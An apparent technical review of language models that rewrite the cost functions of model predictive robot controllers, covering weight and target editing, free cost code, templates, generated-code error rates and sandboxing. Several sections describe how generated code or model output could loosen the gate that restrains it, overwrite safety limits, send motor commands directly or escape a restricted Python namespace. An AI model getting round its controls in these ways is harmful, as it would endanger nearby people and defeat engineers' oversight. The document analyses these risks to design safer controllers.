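# Bounding what a language model may change in an optimizing robot controller

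## The parts of an optimizing controller and which of them a language model can write

An optimizing controller is a program that moves a robot by repeatedly computing the motion with the lowest cost and executing its first part. The cost is a formula that scores a candidate motion. Its terms might penalize delay, energy use, distance from a planned path or closeness to people. Engineers normally write this formula before the robot goes into service, and changing it takes an expert. In research systems published since 2023, a person can type "go slower" or "drive further away from the wall" while the robot runs, and a large language model's output changes the cost to match.

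The designer of an optimizing robot controller has to decide how much of the optimization problem a language model's output may change. Without limits, one misplaced minus sign in that output can send the robot towards a person it should avoid. Strict limits make most misunderstandings harmless, but many reasonable requests then have no effect.

### How model predictive control works

The most common optimizing controller is model predictive control (MPC). *From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) explains it by comparing two drivers. A simple feedback controller is like a driver in thick fog, who sees only the car directly in front and brakes or accelerates based on that one measurement. MPC is like a driver on a clear day, who sees the bend, the hill and the slow traffic, and can plan the whole sequence of throttle and brake in advance.

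The state is the set of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, and the action is the set of numbers that the controller sends to the motors. A prediction model computes the next state from the current state and an action. The horizon is the number of steps the controller looks ahead. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a tracked rescue robot that climbs stairs with movable flippers. The state has five numbers: position along the stairs, height, pitch, and the angles of the front and rear flippers. The action has three numbers: forward speed and the turning rates of the front and rear flippers. The prediction model is a small neural network, and the horizon is 12 steps of 0.1 seconds.

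Twelve actions of three numbers each give the optimizer 36 numbers to choose. It searches for the 36 with the lowest total cost, the controller sends the first three to the motors, the robot moves for a tenth of a second, and the sensors deliver a new state. Then the search starts again. A full cycle takes no more than 100 milliseconds, and the controller deliberately discards the other eleven planned actions. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early system in which a language model sets the objective of an MPC, points out that frequent replanning makes the robot robust to prediction errors and lets a user correct its motion interactively. New weights take effect in the next cycle.

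Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024), in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control*, who put a language model on a wheeled robot that drives among pedestrians, write the general problem in a form that fits most of these systems:

```
minimize     Σ J(x_k, u_k; w, θ)       over the steps k of the horizon
subject to   x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)     dynamics
             x_0 = x_init              starting point
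             x_k in X,  u_k in U       limits on states and actions
             g(x_k, θ_k) ≤ 0           collisions
```

Here x is the state and u the action. The first line adds up the cost J over the horizon. The weights w set the relative importance of each term in the cost, and θ collects other settings, such as a reference speed. The dynamics line contains the prediction model f. Without it, the lowest-cost plan would have the robot jump straight to its goal. The next line makes the plan start where the robot actually is, and the line after that excludes speeds and accelerations beyond what the hardware can deliver or the engineers permit. The last line excludes collisions. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues represent the robot and each pedestrian as discs, so this line requires the distance between the two centres to be at least the sum of the two radii.

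*Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), divides the problem into the same parts: a system model, a cost function and constraints. It defines a hard constraint as one that the system must satisfy at every step, and a soft constraint as one that the system may violate, with a penalty added to the cost. It also relates costs to the rewards that reinforcement learning conventionally maximizes; a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

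The constraints determine which motions are admissible, and the cost ranks the admissible ones. A badly written cost can therefore make the controller choose a terrible motion, but only an admissible one.

That protection depends on accurate predictions. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues assume that pedestrians keep their present velocity, so the prediction is wrong when a pedestrian stops short or turns around, at least until the next cycle. Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues list the need for an accurate model of the robot itself as one of the key limitations of MPC. The solver also may not find the lowest-cost plan, because it works by improving a starting guess. If the guess passes a pedestrian on the left, the solver may never examine passing on the right. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues address this by running several searches in parallel, each passing the obstacles differently, and keeping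 the lowest-cost result.

### A robot passing a person

One decision is enough to show how weights, targets and constraints interact. Suppose that a person is standing on the planned path of a wheeled robot, and that the controller only has to choose the clearance d, in metres, at which the robot passes. Staying on the path would mean d = 0. The problem is:

```
minimize     w_p·d² + w_c·(d − 2)²
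subject to   d ≥ 0.5
```

The first term penalizes leaving the path. The second penalizes any clearance other than 2 metres. Setting the derivative to zero gives w_p·d + w_c·(d − 2) = 0, and with r = w_c/w_p for the ratio of the weights, the best clearance is

d = 2r/(1 + r).

Equal weights give a passing distance of 1.0 m, a ratio of 3 gives 1.5 m, and a ratio of 9 gives 1.8 m. At r = 1/3 the formula gives exactly 0.5 m, the minimum the constraint allows. Below that ratio, the constraint keeps the distance at 0.5 m. With r = 0.1, for example, minimizing the cost alone would give 0.18 m, but the robot passes at 0.5 m.

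Only the ratio of the two weights matters. Doubling both doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so a clearance weight of 50 is meaningless without the other weight. The formula sets a target clearance of 2 metres, but the robot never keeps that distance while the path term has any weight, because the optimizer trades the target against everything else in the cost.

### Why put a language model on top

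The optimizer solves this problem in milliseconds, but it can't translate the sentence "she is nervous around robots" into a value for w_c, which a language model can do. Yu and colleagues argue that the cost (they use a reward) is the natural place to connect language to the controller, because people usually describe outcomes, such as a robot standing up, rather than torques on a hip motor. Language models have also seen very little text about motor commands in training.

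The model is slow, however. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues called GPT-4o-mini over the internet, and replies took 1.2 to 4.0 seconds on average, depending on the task. A request usually needs more than one reply, so a user saw the effect of a changed weight after about 3 seconds and of a new cost function after about 7. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the on-board computer of a one-tenth-scale car. Replies took about 30 seconds on average before they compressed the model and 5.5 seconds afterwards. Their prompts give the car's usual speed as 5 to 7 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the car travels nearly 28 metres during a 5.5-second wait.

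The language model therefore usually acts as a slow supervisor over a fast inner loop, as Du and Chan (2026) describe in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of such systems. The model sets parameters every few seconds or minutes, and the controller uses them unchanged until the next reply. If a call fails, the old parameters stay in force. Even when a call succeeds, the reply is based on data that are some seconds old. Gan and colleagues freeze the robot's motion while the model processes an instruction, whereas Baumann and colleagues let the controller carry on under the old settings. This makes more sense for a car at speed, but it means that for several seconds the car keeps doing what its passenger has just objected to.

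Du and Chan argue that the more tightly a language model is coupled to the fast loop, the weaker the available guarantees become. For the supervisory arrangement, they suggest that if the inner loop tolerates bounded disturbances and the error in the model's parameters is bounded, then the robot's deviation is bounded too. They call this a design template, not a theorem, and regard the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Even a stability proof would not cover how the robot's motion affects people, since a robot that moves smoothly past a frightened person at half a metre is still stable.

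A controller can leave out the optimizer. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had language models generate the control actions directly and found that a prompt alone produced viable control. They also tried a prompt that asked for less actuator use. A prompt-only controller has no optimization problem in which to place a limit, so any limit has to come from the prompt or from a separate module downstream of the model.

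### What the model may write

The designer of an optimizing controller can define an editable set, the list of controller quantities that the language model's output may change. Many systems add a gate, ordinary software between the model and the controller that clips, slows or rejects proposed changes. The table lists the possible permissions from narrowest to broadest.

| The model may write | In the example | What this makes possible |
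|---|---|---|
| A target value | the 2 in (d − 2)² | A different aim for the same task: "give her three metres" |
| Weights | w_p and w_c | A different compromise between the same aims: "be more careful" |
| A choice among given terms | whether the cost includes the clearance term | Different tasks, assembled from parts that engineers wrote |
| New cost code | any formula in d, or in whatever else the program can read | Tasks for which no engineer wrote a term |
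| Extra constraints | d ≥ 1.2, alongside d ≥ 0.5 | Wishes that the optimizer may not trade away |
| The limits of existing constraints | the 0.5 | Tasks that the standing limits forbid, such as squeezing through a narrow gap |
| The gate's own settings | the largest step by which w_c may change per instruction | Faster adaptation, and a way round the gate |

The table is ordered by how much of the problem the model can change, but danger does not rise steadily in that order. If a weight has no lower limit, the model can set w_c = 0, which removes the clearance term just as deleting it from the code would. Adding a constraint comes later in the table, but it can only remove motions from the admissible set. At worst it removes all of them, as d ≥ 1.2 would in a corridor with room for only 0.9, and the solver then finds no solution.

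Published systems combine the permissions in ways that do not follow the ladder. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let the model write new cost code but leave the collision constraints to the engineers. Baumann and colleagues fix the form of the cost but let the model change its weights, the bounds on speed and acceleration, and the safety margin to the edge of the track, which has a default of 0.45 and a permitted range from 0 to 1.0. They say the MPC ensures safety by satisfying its constraints, but for the track margin, it enforces only the value the model last wrote.

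The design by Gan and colleagues appears to be the only case of the last row. Their gate caps how far any parameter may move in one update and then smooths the change. The symbols for the cap and the smoothing factor also appear in their list of parameters that the language model adapts, so the design, read literally, lets the model loosen the gate that restrains it. However, the paper also uses these symbols for a limit on how fast the robot's own commands may change, so each symbol may have two meanings, which the software may well keep separate.

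### How an objective becomes harmful

A harmful objective is a cost function whose optimal motion would injure someone, damage something or otherwise do what the people concerned would reject. The optimizer minimizes it as efficiently as any other. A harmful objective can arise in several ways, and the example of the robot passing a person shows that each requires only a small change.

A wrong sign is the simplest error. With a minus sign in front of the clearance term and both weights equal to 1, the cost simplifies to 4d − 4, which is lowest at the smallest clearance the constraint allows. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues asked the model ten times for a cost that would maximize the distance to the closest human, and once it produced a cost that minimized that distance. They suspect this happened because the request was unusual.

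A missing term is not visible in the terms that remain. If the model omits the clearance term, only w_p·d² is left. Every part of that expression is correct, but its minimum is at d = 0, in the middle of the person.

Errors of scale are harder to spot because the formula has the right shape. If the model uses centimetres for the path deviation and metres for the clearance, the path term grows by a factor of 10,000, r falls by the same factor, and the preferred clearance drops from 1 metre to a fifth of a millimetre. The opposite slip, with the clearance term in centimetres, makes the robot detour by almost exactly 2 metres whatever trade-off the weights were meant to set. A related slip appears in the safe-distance term that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues give for their system, which subtracts the safe distance from the *square* of the distance to the person. For a setting of 1.5 metres,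 that difference reaches zero at about 1.22 metres. This may be only a misprint, but a reader could easily miss it, as could an engineer reviewing generated code.

A wrong target is correctly formed but has incorrect content, such as 0.2 instead of 2, or a term that measures the distance to the nearest wall when the instruction was about the nearest person.

In the remaining kind, the model faithfully translates a harmful request. For example, someone says "get as close to him as you can", and the model writes a clearance term with a target of 0. Comparing the code with the instruction will show no discrepancy.

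With equal weights, every one of these examples except the robot that detours too widely ends with the robot at 0.5 metres, because the hard constraint holds no matter how the cost went wrong. That is a strong argument for having a hard constraint. But the condition d ≥ 0.5 limits only how close the robot gets. A robot that blocks a doorway at 0.6 metres, or follows someone down a corridor at that distance, still satisfies it.

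### Requested limits and enforced limits

A designer who wants the robot to keep a minimum distance can write that in the prompt or in the software, but the prompt is a much weaker control. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues ran ten simulations in a corridor for each of six instructions. With the instruction "Try to keep a distance of at least 1.5m from pedestrians," the smallest distance to a pedestrian averaged 1.16 metres, compared with 0.22 metres without the extra instruction. The instruction had a large effect but did not enforce a minimum, though it only asked the robot to "try". The robot hit nobody in any of the sixty runs, and collision avoidance was a constraint in the optimizer that no instruction could relax.

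The shortfall can occur even when the model follows the request. In the running example, if the model is asked for 1.5 metres and writes 1.5 as the new target, equal weights give a clearance of 0.75 metres. To obtain 1.5 metres, the model would have to leave the target at 2 and raise the ratio of the weights to 3, or write a constraint, if it has permission.

The limits a prompt sets on the model's own output are also requests, which the model may not follow. Baumann and colleagues list the adjustable parameters in their prompt and add, in capitals, that the model must use the exact names and create no new ones. A sample reply in the same paper nevertheless sets several parameters that are not on the printed list, including `dv_min` and `boundary_inflation`. The reply may belong to another version of the list. Either way, the program that reads the reply determines whether an unknown name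 is discarded or passed on.

How often a model obeys a limit in its prompt has to be measured, and the rate can change with the model and the wording. A limit enforced in software applies to every output, including untested ones. If a gate in the running example keeps the ratio r between 1/3 and 9, the terms and the target stay fixed, and the model cannot edit the gate's range, then the clearance that minimizes the cost lies between 0.5 and 1.8 metres whatever the model writes.

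## Letting the model write the cost function as free code

Free-form cost code is a cost function that the language model writes as a program, using terms it devises itself. It lets people ask for tasks that no engineer prepared. The navigation robot of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues is a good case to study in detail because they described each step from the typed instruction to the solver and counted how often the generated code was correct.

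### From an instruction to a new cost

The robot's cost for following a path has five terms. Two penalize deviation from the path, one penalizes deviation from a reference speed, and two penalize acceleration and turning. When a user types an instruction, a first call to the language model checks the code of the current cost to determine whether minimizing that cost could satisfy the instruction. "Be smoother" only needs new numbers, but "Follow the closest human" needs a new function, so it goes to a second call.

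The prompt for the second call leaves the design to the model but provides the skeleton of the function and six ready-made terms: the five above and the squared distance to a goal. The model can use a ready-made term by naming it, which shortens the reply, and the terms also serve as sample code for new ones. The prompt requires the terms for speed, acceleration and turning in every function. In a new term, the model should square a quantity that the robot must keep small and take the inverse of one that it must make large. Every operation should be smooth and differentiable, and conditions should use the function `if_else`.

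The rules on smoothness and conditions come from the solver, which improves a plan by following the slope of the cost. CasADi, the library that supplies the slopes, treats the cost as a symbolic formula. When the generated code runs, the robot's future positions are symbols without values, so an ordinary Python `if` can't be used to check which of two people is closer. `if_else` writes both possibilities into the formula, and the solver uses one of them once the positions have values.

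None of the six ready-made terms mentions people. For "follow the closest human", the model therefore has to invent one, and the resulting cost is:

```
J = w_h·‖o_h − p‖² + w_v·(v − v_ref)² + w_a·a² + w_ω·ω²
```

Here p is the robot's position, o_h the position of the nearest person, v the speed, v_ref the reference speed, a the acceleration and ω the turning rate. The last three terms are the compulsory ones. The first is new and is lowest when the robot and the person are in the same place, so only the collision constraint keeps the robot from running into the person it follows. The formula also picks the nearest person again at every planned step, so the robot can change whom it follows when two people cross. This matches the literal instruction, though the speaker may have had one person in mind.

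The software then regenerates the solver from the new function and loads it into the running controller. In a third call, the model rates the importance of each term and chooses settings such as the reference speed. The software converts the ratings into weights. With GPT-4o-mini in 2024, the three calls took 1.9, 4.0 and 1.2 seconds on average, so a new cost function takes about 7 seconds. Changing only the weights and settings takes about 3 seconds because it skips the second call. These times cover only the model's replies and exclude any time spent rebuilding the solver.

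### Sixty generated costs

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues gave the cost-writing step six instructions, ten times each. They counted a reply as correct if the code ran without errors and fulfilled the instruction.

| Instruction | Correct | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 10 of 10 | |
| Reach the goal | 10 of 10 | |
| Maximize the distance to the closest human | 9 of 10 | The code minimized the distance |
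| Minimize the distance to the closest human | 10 of 10 | |
| Go to the goal while keeping a safe distance from humans | 9 of 10 | The code contained the safe distance as a fixed number |
| Follow the closest human | 10 of 10 | |

In total, 58 of 60 trials succeeded. For the path and the goal, the model could use ready-made terms. Both failures came from the four instructions that required new terms, where 38 of 40 trials succeeded. Ten trials per instruction also give little evidence about any single instruction, because one that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten in about 6% of cases.

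The failure that sends the robot towards the person it should avoid is much more dangerous than the fixed safe distance. With a fixed distance, the robot still stays away from the person, but the user can't adjust the distance in 3 seconds by saying "take more distance", because the number is no longer a parameter and the model has to write a new function.

In the example of the robot passing a person, the same reversal turns the cost at equal weights into d² − (d − 2)², or 4d − 4, and the robot passes at the 0.5-metre limit instead of at 1 metre. If the user then asks the robot to keep further away, the language model may raise the clearance weight, but this can't repair the error. The robot stays at 0.5 metres as long as the clearance weight is no larger than the path weight. At three times the path weight, the cost becomes −2d² + 12d − 12, which rises until d = 3 and then falls without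 limit. Beyond 5.5 metres, it is lower than at 0.5 metres. In a corridor the robot therefore still passes at 0.5 metres, but in an open hall the lowest-cost plan may be to drive away from the person until a wall or the end of the planning horizon stops it. Whether the solver finds that plan or the 0.5-metre pass depends on its starting guess.

The rule about inverses prevents the runaway. If the clearance term is 1/(d² + ε), where ε is a tiny number that avoids division by zero, the best clearance is nearly the fourth root of the ratio of the weights, which gives 1 metre for equal weights and 2 metres for a ratio of 16. The clearance term flattens out with distance, so the path term eventually outweighs it. But the model still has to choose between the square and the inverse. If it squares the distance when told to maximize it, both terms shrink as the distance does, and the robot is back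 at 0.5 metres.

A squared distance to the nearest person is also the right term for "follow the closest human", so an engineer who reviews the code without the instruction cannot tell that it is wrong.

### Free cost code for a robot arm

*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) gives GPT-4o even more freedom. Its robot arm pushes, grasps and flips objects. The model writes the cost in Python, using any terms it can build from the available positions and actions. It can also split a task into stages, each with its own cost and a condition for moving on. The optimizer tries 256 random variations of the current plan in simulation and averages them, giving far more weight to the low-cost ones. This method doesn't need the slope of the cost function, so the cost can include terms that change abruptly, such as a fixed penalty for every moment without contact.

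In one task, the arm had to flip a box by pressing it against a wall. CoRAL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for a human expert's single cost function, 9 for the expert's staged costs, and 1 for the earlier system of Yu and colleagues, in which the model writes the objective once. After repeated failures, CoRAL's model revises the cost and its estimates of mass and friction. Without that revision, the success rate fell to 2 in 10, so most of the gain seems to come from being able to fail and try again, not from free code alone. Repeated failure is acceptable when flipping a box but not when the robot is passing a person.

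Cicek and colleagues report two kinds of error in the generated costs. Sometimes the model set one weight a thousand times higher than another, and the optimizer in effect ignored the weaker term. They addressed this by prompting the model to justify its weights and keep them comparable, typically between 0.1 and 10. In tasks with several stages, the model sometimes wrote an incomplete or ambiguous condition for moving to the next stage, so the arm switched too early or too late. These structural errors occurred in fewer than 10% of trials but did more damage than slightly wrong weights.

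They argue that such failures are easy to recognize, because the cost stays high or the object doesn't move as it should in the current stage. But when the model reverses a sign in the cost function, the cost doesn't stay high. The optimizer easily minimizes 4d − 4, and the cost is low whenever the robot is too close. To detect that the object isn't moving as it should, the system needs some account of what the person wanted other than the faulty cost.

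### Error rates of newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are now old models. Nobody appears to have repeated the sixty-trial test with a current model, so the available 2026 figures come from related tasks.

The most useful of them separate code that fails from code that runs but solves the wrong problem. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) covers 561 general optimization tasks, none specific to robots, in which a language model writes the program that sets up the problem for a commercial solver. GPT-5.5 got 447 right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 442. In another 23 cases for GPT-5.5 and 36 for Opus 4.6, the solver reported an optimal solution but the objective value was wrong. So among solutions reported as optimal, just under 5% of GPT-5.5's and about 7.5% of Opus 4.6's were wrong. These errors can come from the constraints as well as the cost, and the tasks are too different from the 2024 test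 to show a trend. But the results do show that recent models still write programs that run without errors and solve the wrong problem.

In other studies, most failures were obvious. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), GPT-5 turned instructions into specifications, from which a separate tool computed a controller. The evaluation measured how often the tool found a feasible controller and how often that controller also did what the instruction asked, as judged by scripts and manual inspection. Both rates were 85% in the first test scene, and the overall gap between them was small. *M³P-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to write optimization code for robot motion planning. Of the model's failures, 42% were programs that didn't run, and another 18% came from choosing the wrong function of the planning interface, such as a constraint on rotations in a task about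 steering a drone. If a program doesn't run, the robot can keep using its old cost function.

Models do worse at the first attempt when they write the robot's whole control program. Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026), in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, asked five models for a program that steers a simulated robot across a map. On the first attempt, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never passed the full set of tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 passed in 2 of 5 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 3 of 5. In *HuGo* (2026), where a language model writes control code for humanoid robots, a single generated program succeeded 43.9% of the time on average, and the best of ten programs succeeded 79.1% of the time. Such programs are longer than a cost function and leave more room for mistakes, so their failure rates probably overstate how often a current model would get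 a cost function wrong.

Rewards are closer to costs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write additional rewards for agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds. In a world where the agent has to get past lava, agents trained on the task's own reward succeeded 64.4% of the time, and those with a generated reward only 38.2%. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the harm is uncertain. In a task with a key and a door, success depended almost entirely on which reward the model wrote. The standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward.

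One of the two most common faults was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which the agent repeatedly collects a small bonus without finishing the task. This can also happen in an optimizing controller. If the model subtracts a large enough bonus from the cost for each step the robot spends at least 2 metres from everybody, parking in an empty corner will have a lower total cost than crossing a busy room to the goal.

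### Rules that exist only in the prompt

The prompt tells the language model always to include the speed term, but Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe no program that checks whether the generated function contains it. A function without the term still runs, and the solver still accepts it. A robot told to follow the closest human would then move quickly toward that person, slowed only by the acceleration penalty and the hard limits.

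A designer can prevent the omission by having the software add the three compulsory terms itself, so that the model writes only the new part. The new part could still contain −(v − v_ref)², which cancels the speed term at equal weights. The importance ratings also start at 0, and a rating of 0 removes a term's effect even though the term is still in the code.

In *Model Predictive Control and Safety Constraint Generation*, Song, Kang and colleagues rely on the prompt for more than a speed term. For their simulated robot arm, GPT-4o writes both the objective and the constraints that keep the gripper away from obstacles. Whenever a command implies a safety concern, the prompt requires obstacle avoidance with a safety margin between 0.025 and 0.05 metres, depending on how strongly the command expresses that concern. A separate module parses the formulas and passes them to the controller.

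Song and colleagues show that the arm passes close to an obstacle when told to keep moderately clear of it and makes a wider detour when told never to hit it, so the model can follow the rules. But they describe no step that compares the margin with the permitted range or checks that every obstacle has a constraint. If the model wrote an out-of-range margin such as 0.0025, or left out the constraint for one of four obstacles, nothing in the described design would stop the controller from using the result. One line of code that clips the margin would fix the first problem. Read literally, the prompt also requires no obstacle avoidance for a plain command such as "move the gripper to the red cube".

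Leaving constraints to the prompt is riskier than leaving cost terms to it. In the passing example, the reversed sign is survivable only because of the condition d ≥ 0.5. If the model is also responsible for writing that condition and omits it, minimizing the cost 4d − 4 takes the robot all the way to d = 0.

In a GPT-5.2 run that Tripathi and colleagues print in detail, an automatic test enforced a restriction that the prompt alone did not. The prompt lists the libraries that a generated program may use, but three successive versions of the program used a forbidden one, the scientific library `scipy`. The test caught it every time, and the fourth version passed.

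In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model, prompted to err on the side of caution, writes a function that labels situations as unsafe. A program then tests the function on recorded data. The function must flag every known unsafe sample, and the share of safe samples it flags by mistake must lie within a preset range. If it fails, the model gets the results and tries again. If no function passes before the attempts run out, the system uses the best one even though it failed the test.

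### What generated code can reach

If the controller runs a cost function as unrestricted Python code, that code can do whatever the controller's own process can do. It can delete files, open network connections, or loop forever so that the next plan never arrives. It can also import the module that stores the limit of 0.5 metres and overwrite that limit with 0. The argument that a bad cost can only choose among admissible motions therefore holds for a formula, but not for code that can change which motions are admissible.

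Generated code could also bypass the optimizer. The robot used by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues runs on ROS, a widely used framework in which the parts of a robot's software exchange messages. In a default installation, any program on the same network can send a speed command to the motors. None of the systems described here is reported to have done this. An accident is more likely, such as generated code reusing a name the controller depends on. But Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe no restriction on what the generated function may import or call.

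Only a typed instruction can make the language model write a new cost function. The robot can also photograph its surroundings, and the model then describes what they imply for the robot's driving, but the software passes that description only to the call that sets numbers and keeps the existing cost function. A misleading sign in front of the camera could therefore change the weights or the reference speed, but not the function's code.

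One way to restrict execution is to remove the functions that can do harm. Wang and colleagues run each generated reward in a namespace that contains only mathematical functions and a few basics such as `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`, so a program that tries to open a file stops with an error. They also test the function on dummy inputs first and give the model up to three further attempts if it fails. The restricted namespace protects well against accidents but less well against a deliberate attack, because Python objects hold references to their classes, and code can often follow these back to the removed functions.

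The stronger arrangement is a sandbox, a separate process that has no network access, cannot change files, runs under time and memory limits, and passes only the finished formula to the controller. It will also stop some harmless programs. *NS-Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that analyses neuroscience data and runs its code in a sandbox that blocks unlisted libraries. Of 325 attempts, 25 failed because of the code, and 8 of those had tried to import a blocked library. All 25 produced an explicit error, but a script that ran and computed the wrong thing would not count as a code failure. In the navigation robot, an explicit error would mean waiting about 4 more seconds for another attempt while the old cost function stays in force.

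The designer can also have the model write a formula in a restricted expression language instead of general-purpose code. A small parser then accepts only numbers, listed variables, arithmetic and a few functions. Such a formula always finishes evaluating, and it can't import anything or change a constraint. If the parser rejects absolute values and rounding, it also enforces much of the smoothness that the designer could only request in the prompt. Song and colleagues come close to this, because their model returns formulas as text in a fixed structure. But the structure alone doesn't restrict what the text can do. If the receiving program passes it to Python's `eval`, which executes any expression, the text can still import a module. The protection depends on what the parser rejects, which Song and colleagues don't specify for theirs.

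The drawback is that engineers have to anticipate the vocabulary the model will need. The model can write "follow the closest human" as one short cost term if the language has a variable for the distance to the nearest person, but otherwise it can't express the request. The staged tasks of Cicek and colleagues would need a separate mechanism for switching from one cost to the next.

Neither a sandbox nor an expression language ensures that the objective is right. Both accept d² − (d − 2)² as well as d² + (d − 2)². To rule out the minus sign, the designer has to fix the terms as well as the language. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a later paper by the lead author of the navigation robot work, moves in that direction. In its system for cars, the model writes no cost code. It only rates fixed terms and proposes a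 reference speed, and the user confirms both before they take effect.

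## Confining the model to a fixed cost template

With a cost template, engineers write every term of the cost function in advance, and the language model only selects terms and fills in their targets and weights. The best-documented early example is Yu and colleagues' 2023 system, which controlled a four-legged robot and a robot hand in simulation. In a blog post, they explained that they would ideally have let the model write the whole reward, but this was still difficult for models, and users would have had to understand the generated code to correct its mistakes.

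### The form of the reward

The reward always has the same form:

```
R(s, a) = − Σ w_i · n_i( r_i(s, a, ψ_i) )
```

Here s is the robot's state and a its action. The residual r_i measures how far the robot is from the target ψ_i for term i. For torso height, the residual is h − ψ, the actual height minus the desired one. The norm n_i turns the residual into a penalty that is lowest when the residual is zero; the experiments use the square. The weight w_i can't be negative. The minus sign in front turns the sum of penalties from a cost into a reward.

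In Yu and colleagues' design, engineers write the residuals, the norms and the minus sign, and the model supplies the targets. The paper is inconsistent about who sets the weights. In the main text, the model adjusts them, but in the appendix, engineers choose default weights and the model can only switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. The functions in the printed prompts take no weight argument, which fits the appendix.

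### One instruction through both stages

The system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 describes the motion in plain English by filling in the blanks of a form. Some blanks take a number and have a default, such as 0.3 metres for torso height. Others offer a choice, such as facing east, south, north or west. Optional lines describe what each foot should do.

One of the test instructions was "Make the robot stand upright on two back feet like a human." In the completed description that Yu and colleagues print as an illustration, the torso pitches up by 90 degrees and rises to 0.7 metres, and both front feet lift to 0.7 metres. The second call receives the description and a list of functions, and writes a short Python program that calls them. One function sets the targets for the torso, another sets the position of a foot, and a third makes a foot step in rhythm. In the sample programs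 for this instruction, the heights are 0.65 metres, the figure that the prompt gives for a robot standing upright. With the default weights, one of these programs produces the following terms:

| Quantity | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the torso | 0.65 m | 1.0 |
| Pitch of the torso | 90° | 0.6 |
| Roll of the torso | 0° | 0.1 |
| Position on the floor | (0, 0) | 0.3 |
| Heading | east | 0.3 |
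| Height of each front foot | 0.65 m | 2 |
| Height of each back foot | 0 m | 2 |

The form requires either a direction or a turning speed, and either a location or a walking speed, so the model specified facing east and standing at the point (0, 0), though nobody had asked for either. If the robot started three metres away, this reward would also pull it back to the origin.

The weights also need care. The engineers chose them to give the terms about the same magnitude, but for this instruction pitch counts twelve times as much as height. The program converts angles to radians, so a robot standing on all four feet has a pitch error of 1.57 and a penalty of 0.6 × 1.57², or about 1.5. Its torso is 0.35 metres too low, which adds a penalty of only 0.12.

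### Errors the form excludes

The cost in the example of the robot passing a person, w_p·d² + w_c·(d − 2)², already has the template's form, with d and d − 2 as the residuals. If neither weight is negative and at least one is positive, the clearance that minimizes the cost lies between 0 and 2 metres. The reversed cost 4d − 4 would need a clearance weight of −1, so the model can't write it. The model also can't write a cost that falls without limit as the robot drives away, because a sum of non-negative penalties never drops below zero.

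The model cannot express "maximize" either, for the same reason. Every term pulls towards a target, so an instruction such as "Spin fast", another of the test tasks, requires the model to choose a turning speed.

A distant target can bring the problem back. If the model sets the target clearance to 1,000 metres instead of 2, equal weights give a preferred clearance of 500 metres. A target that large is at least easy to spot, and a numerical limit would exclude it.

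The template also doesn't prevent the robot from parking in an empty corner, which can happen under free-form code when the bonus for keeping its distance is too large. The template has no bonuses, but over a fixed planning horizon, a penalty of 1 for each step closer than 2 metres ranks plans in the same order as a bonus of 1 for each step at 2 metres or more.

### Errors that still fit the template

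A fixed cost template still lets the model give a target the wrong sign. In one demonstration, a user had the four-legged robot stand up and then asked for a moonwalk, in which the feet should swing as if walking forward while the body moves backward. The model correctly set the body's speed to −0.2 metres per second but also set the swing of the feet to −0.2, so the robot would have walked backward. The user had to explain what a moonwalk is before the model changed the swing to +0.2.

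The model can also omit necessary terms. When Yu and colleagues removed the first stage and had the model translate instructions directly into function calls, both printed programs for "Turn on the faucet" rewarded an open faucet but had no term for bringing the hand to the handle. Every plan in which the hand misses the handle then has the same cost, so nothing guides the optimizer toward the handle.

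The model can combine valid terms into a cost that defeats the task. *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a template for a robot arm that had to place a blackboard eraser on a box and let go. In one trial, the model left the term for holding the eraser in the final stage, so the gripper never released it. After another simulated run, the model removed the term and the placement succeeded.

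Yu and colleagues do not describe any program that limits the targets. Their prompts give ranges for a few values, such as 0 to 1 for the share of time a foot spends in the air, but state no maximum for torso height. They also tell the model to assume the robot can do anything. If the model wrote a torso height of 5 metres, nothing in the described design would reject it.

The planner has no hard constraints in the paper's formulation. It looks for the actions with the highest total reward under the simulated physics, with no constraint that rules out collisions or forbidden states. When Yu and colleagues moved to a real arm, they found that the optimizer sometimes chose movements too dynamic for the hardware. They added a soft constraint that penalizes hand speeds above 0.3, joint speeds above 0.7, and other abrupt movements. The call that activates this penalty appears in the printed reward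 programs for the arm, so the protection seems to depend on the model including that call.

In the passing example, a template with no hard constraint gives little protection against a bad target. With a target of 0.2 metres and equal weights, the robot would pass at 0.1 metres.

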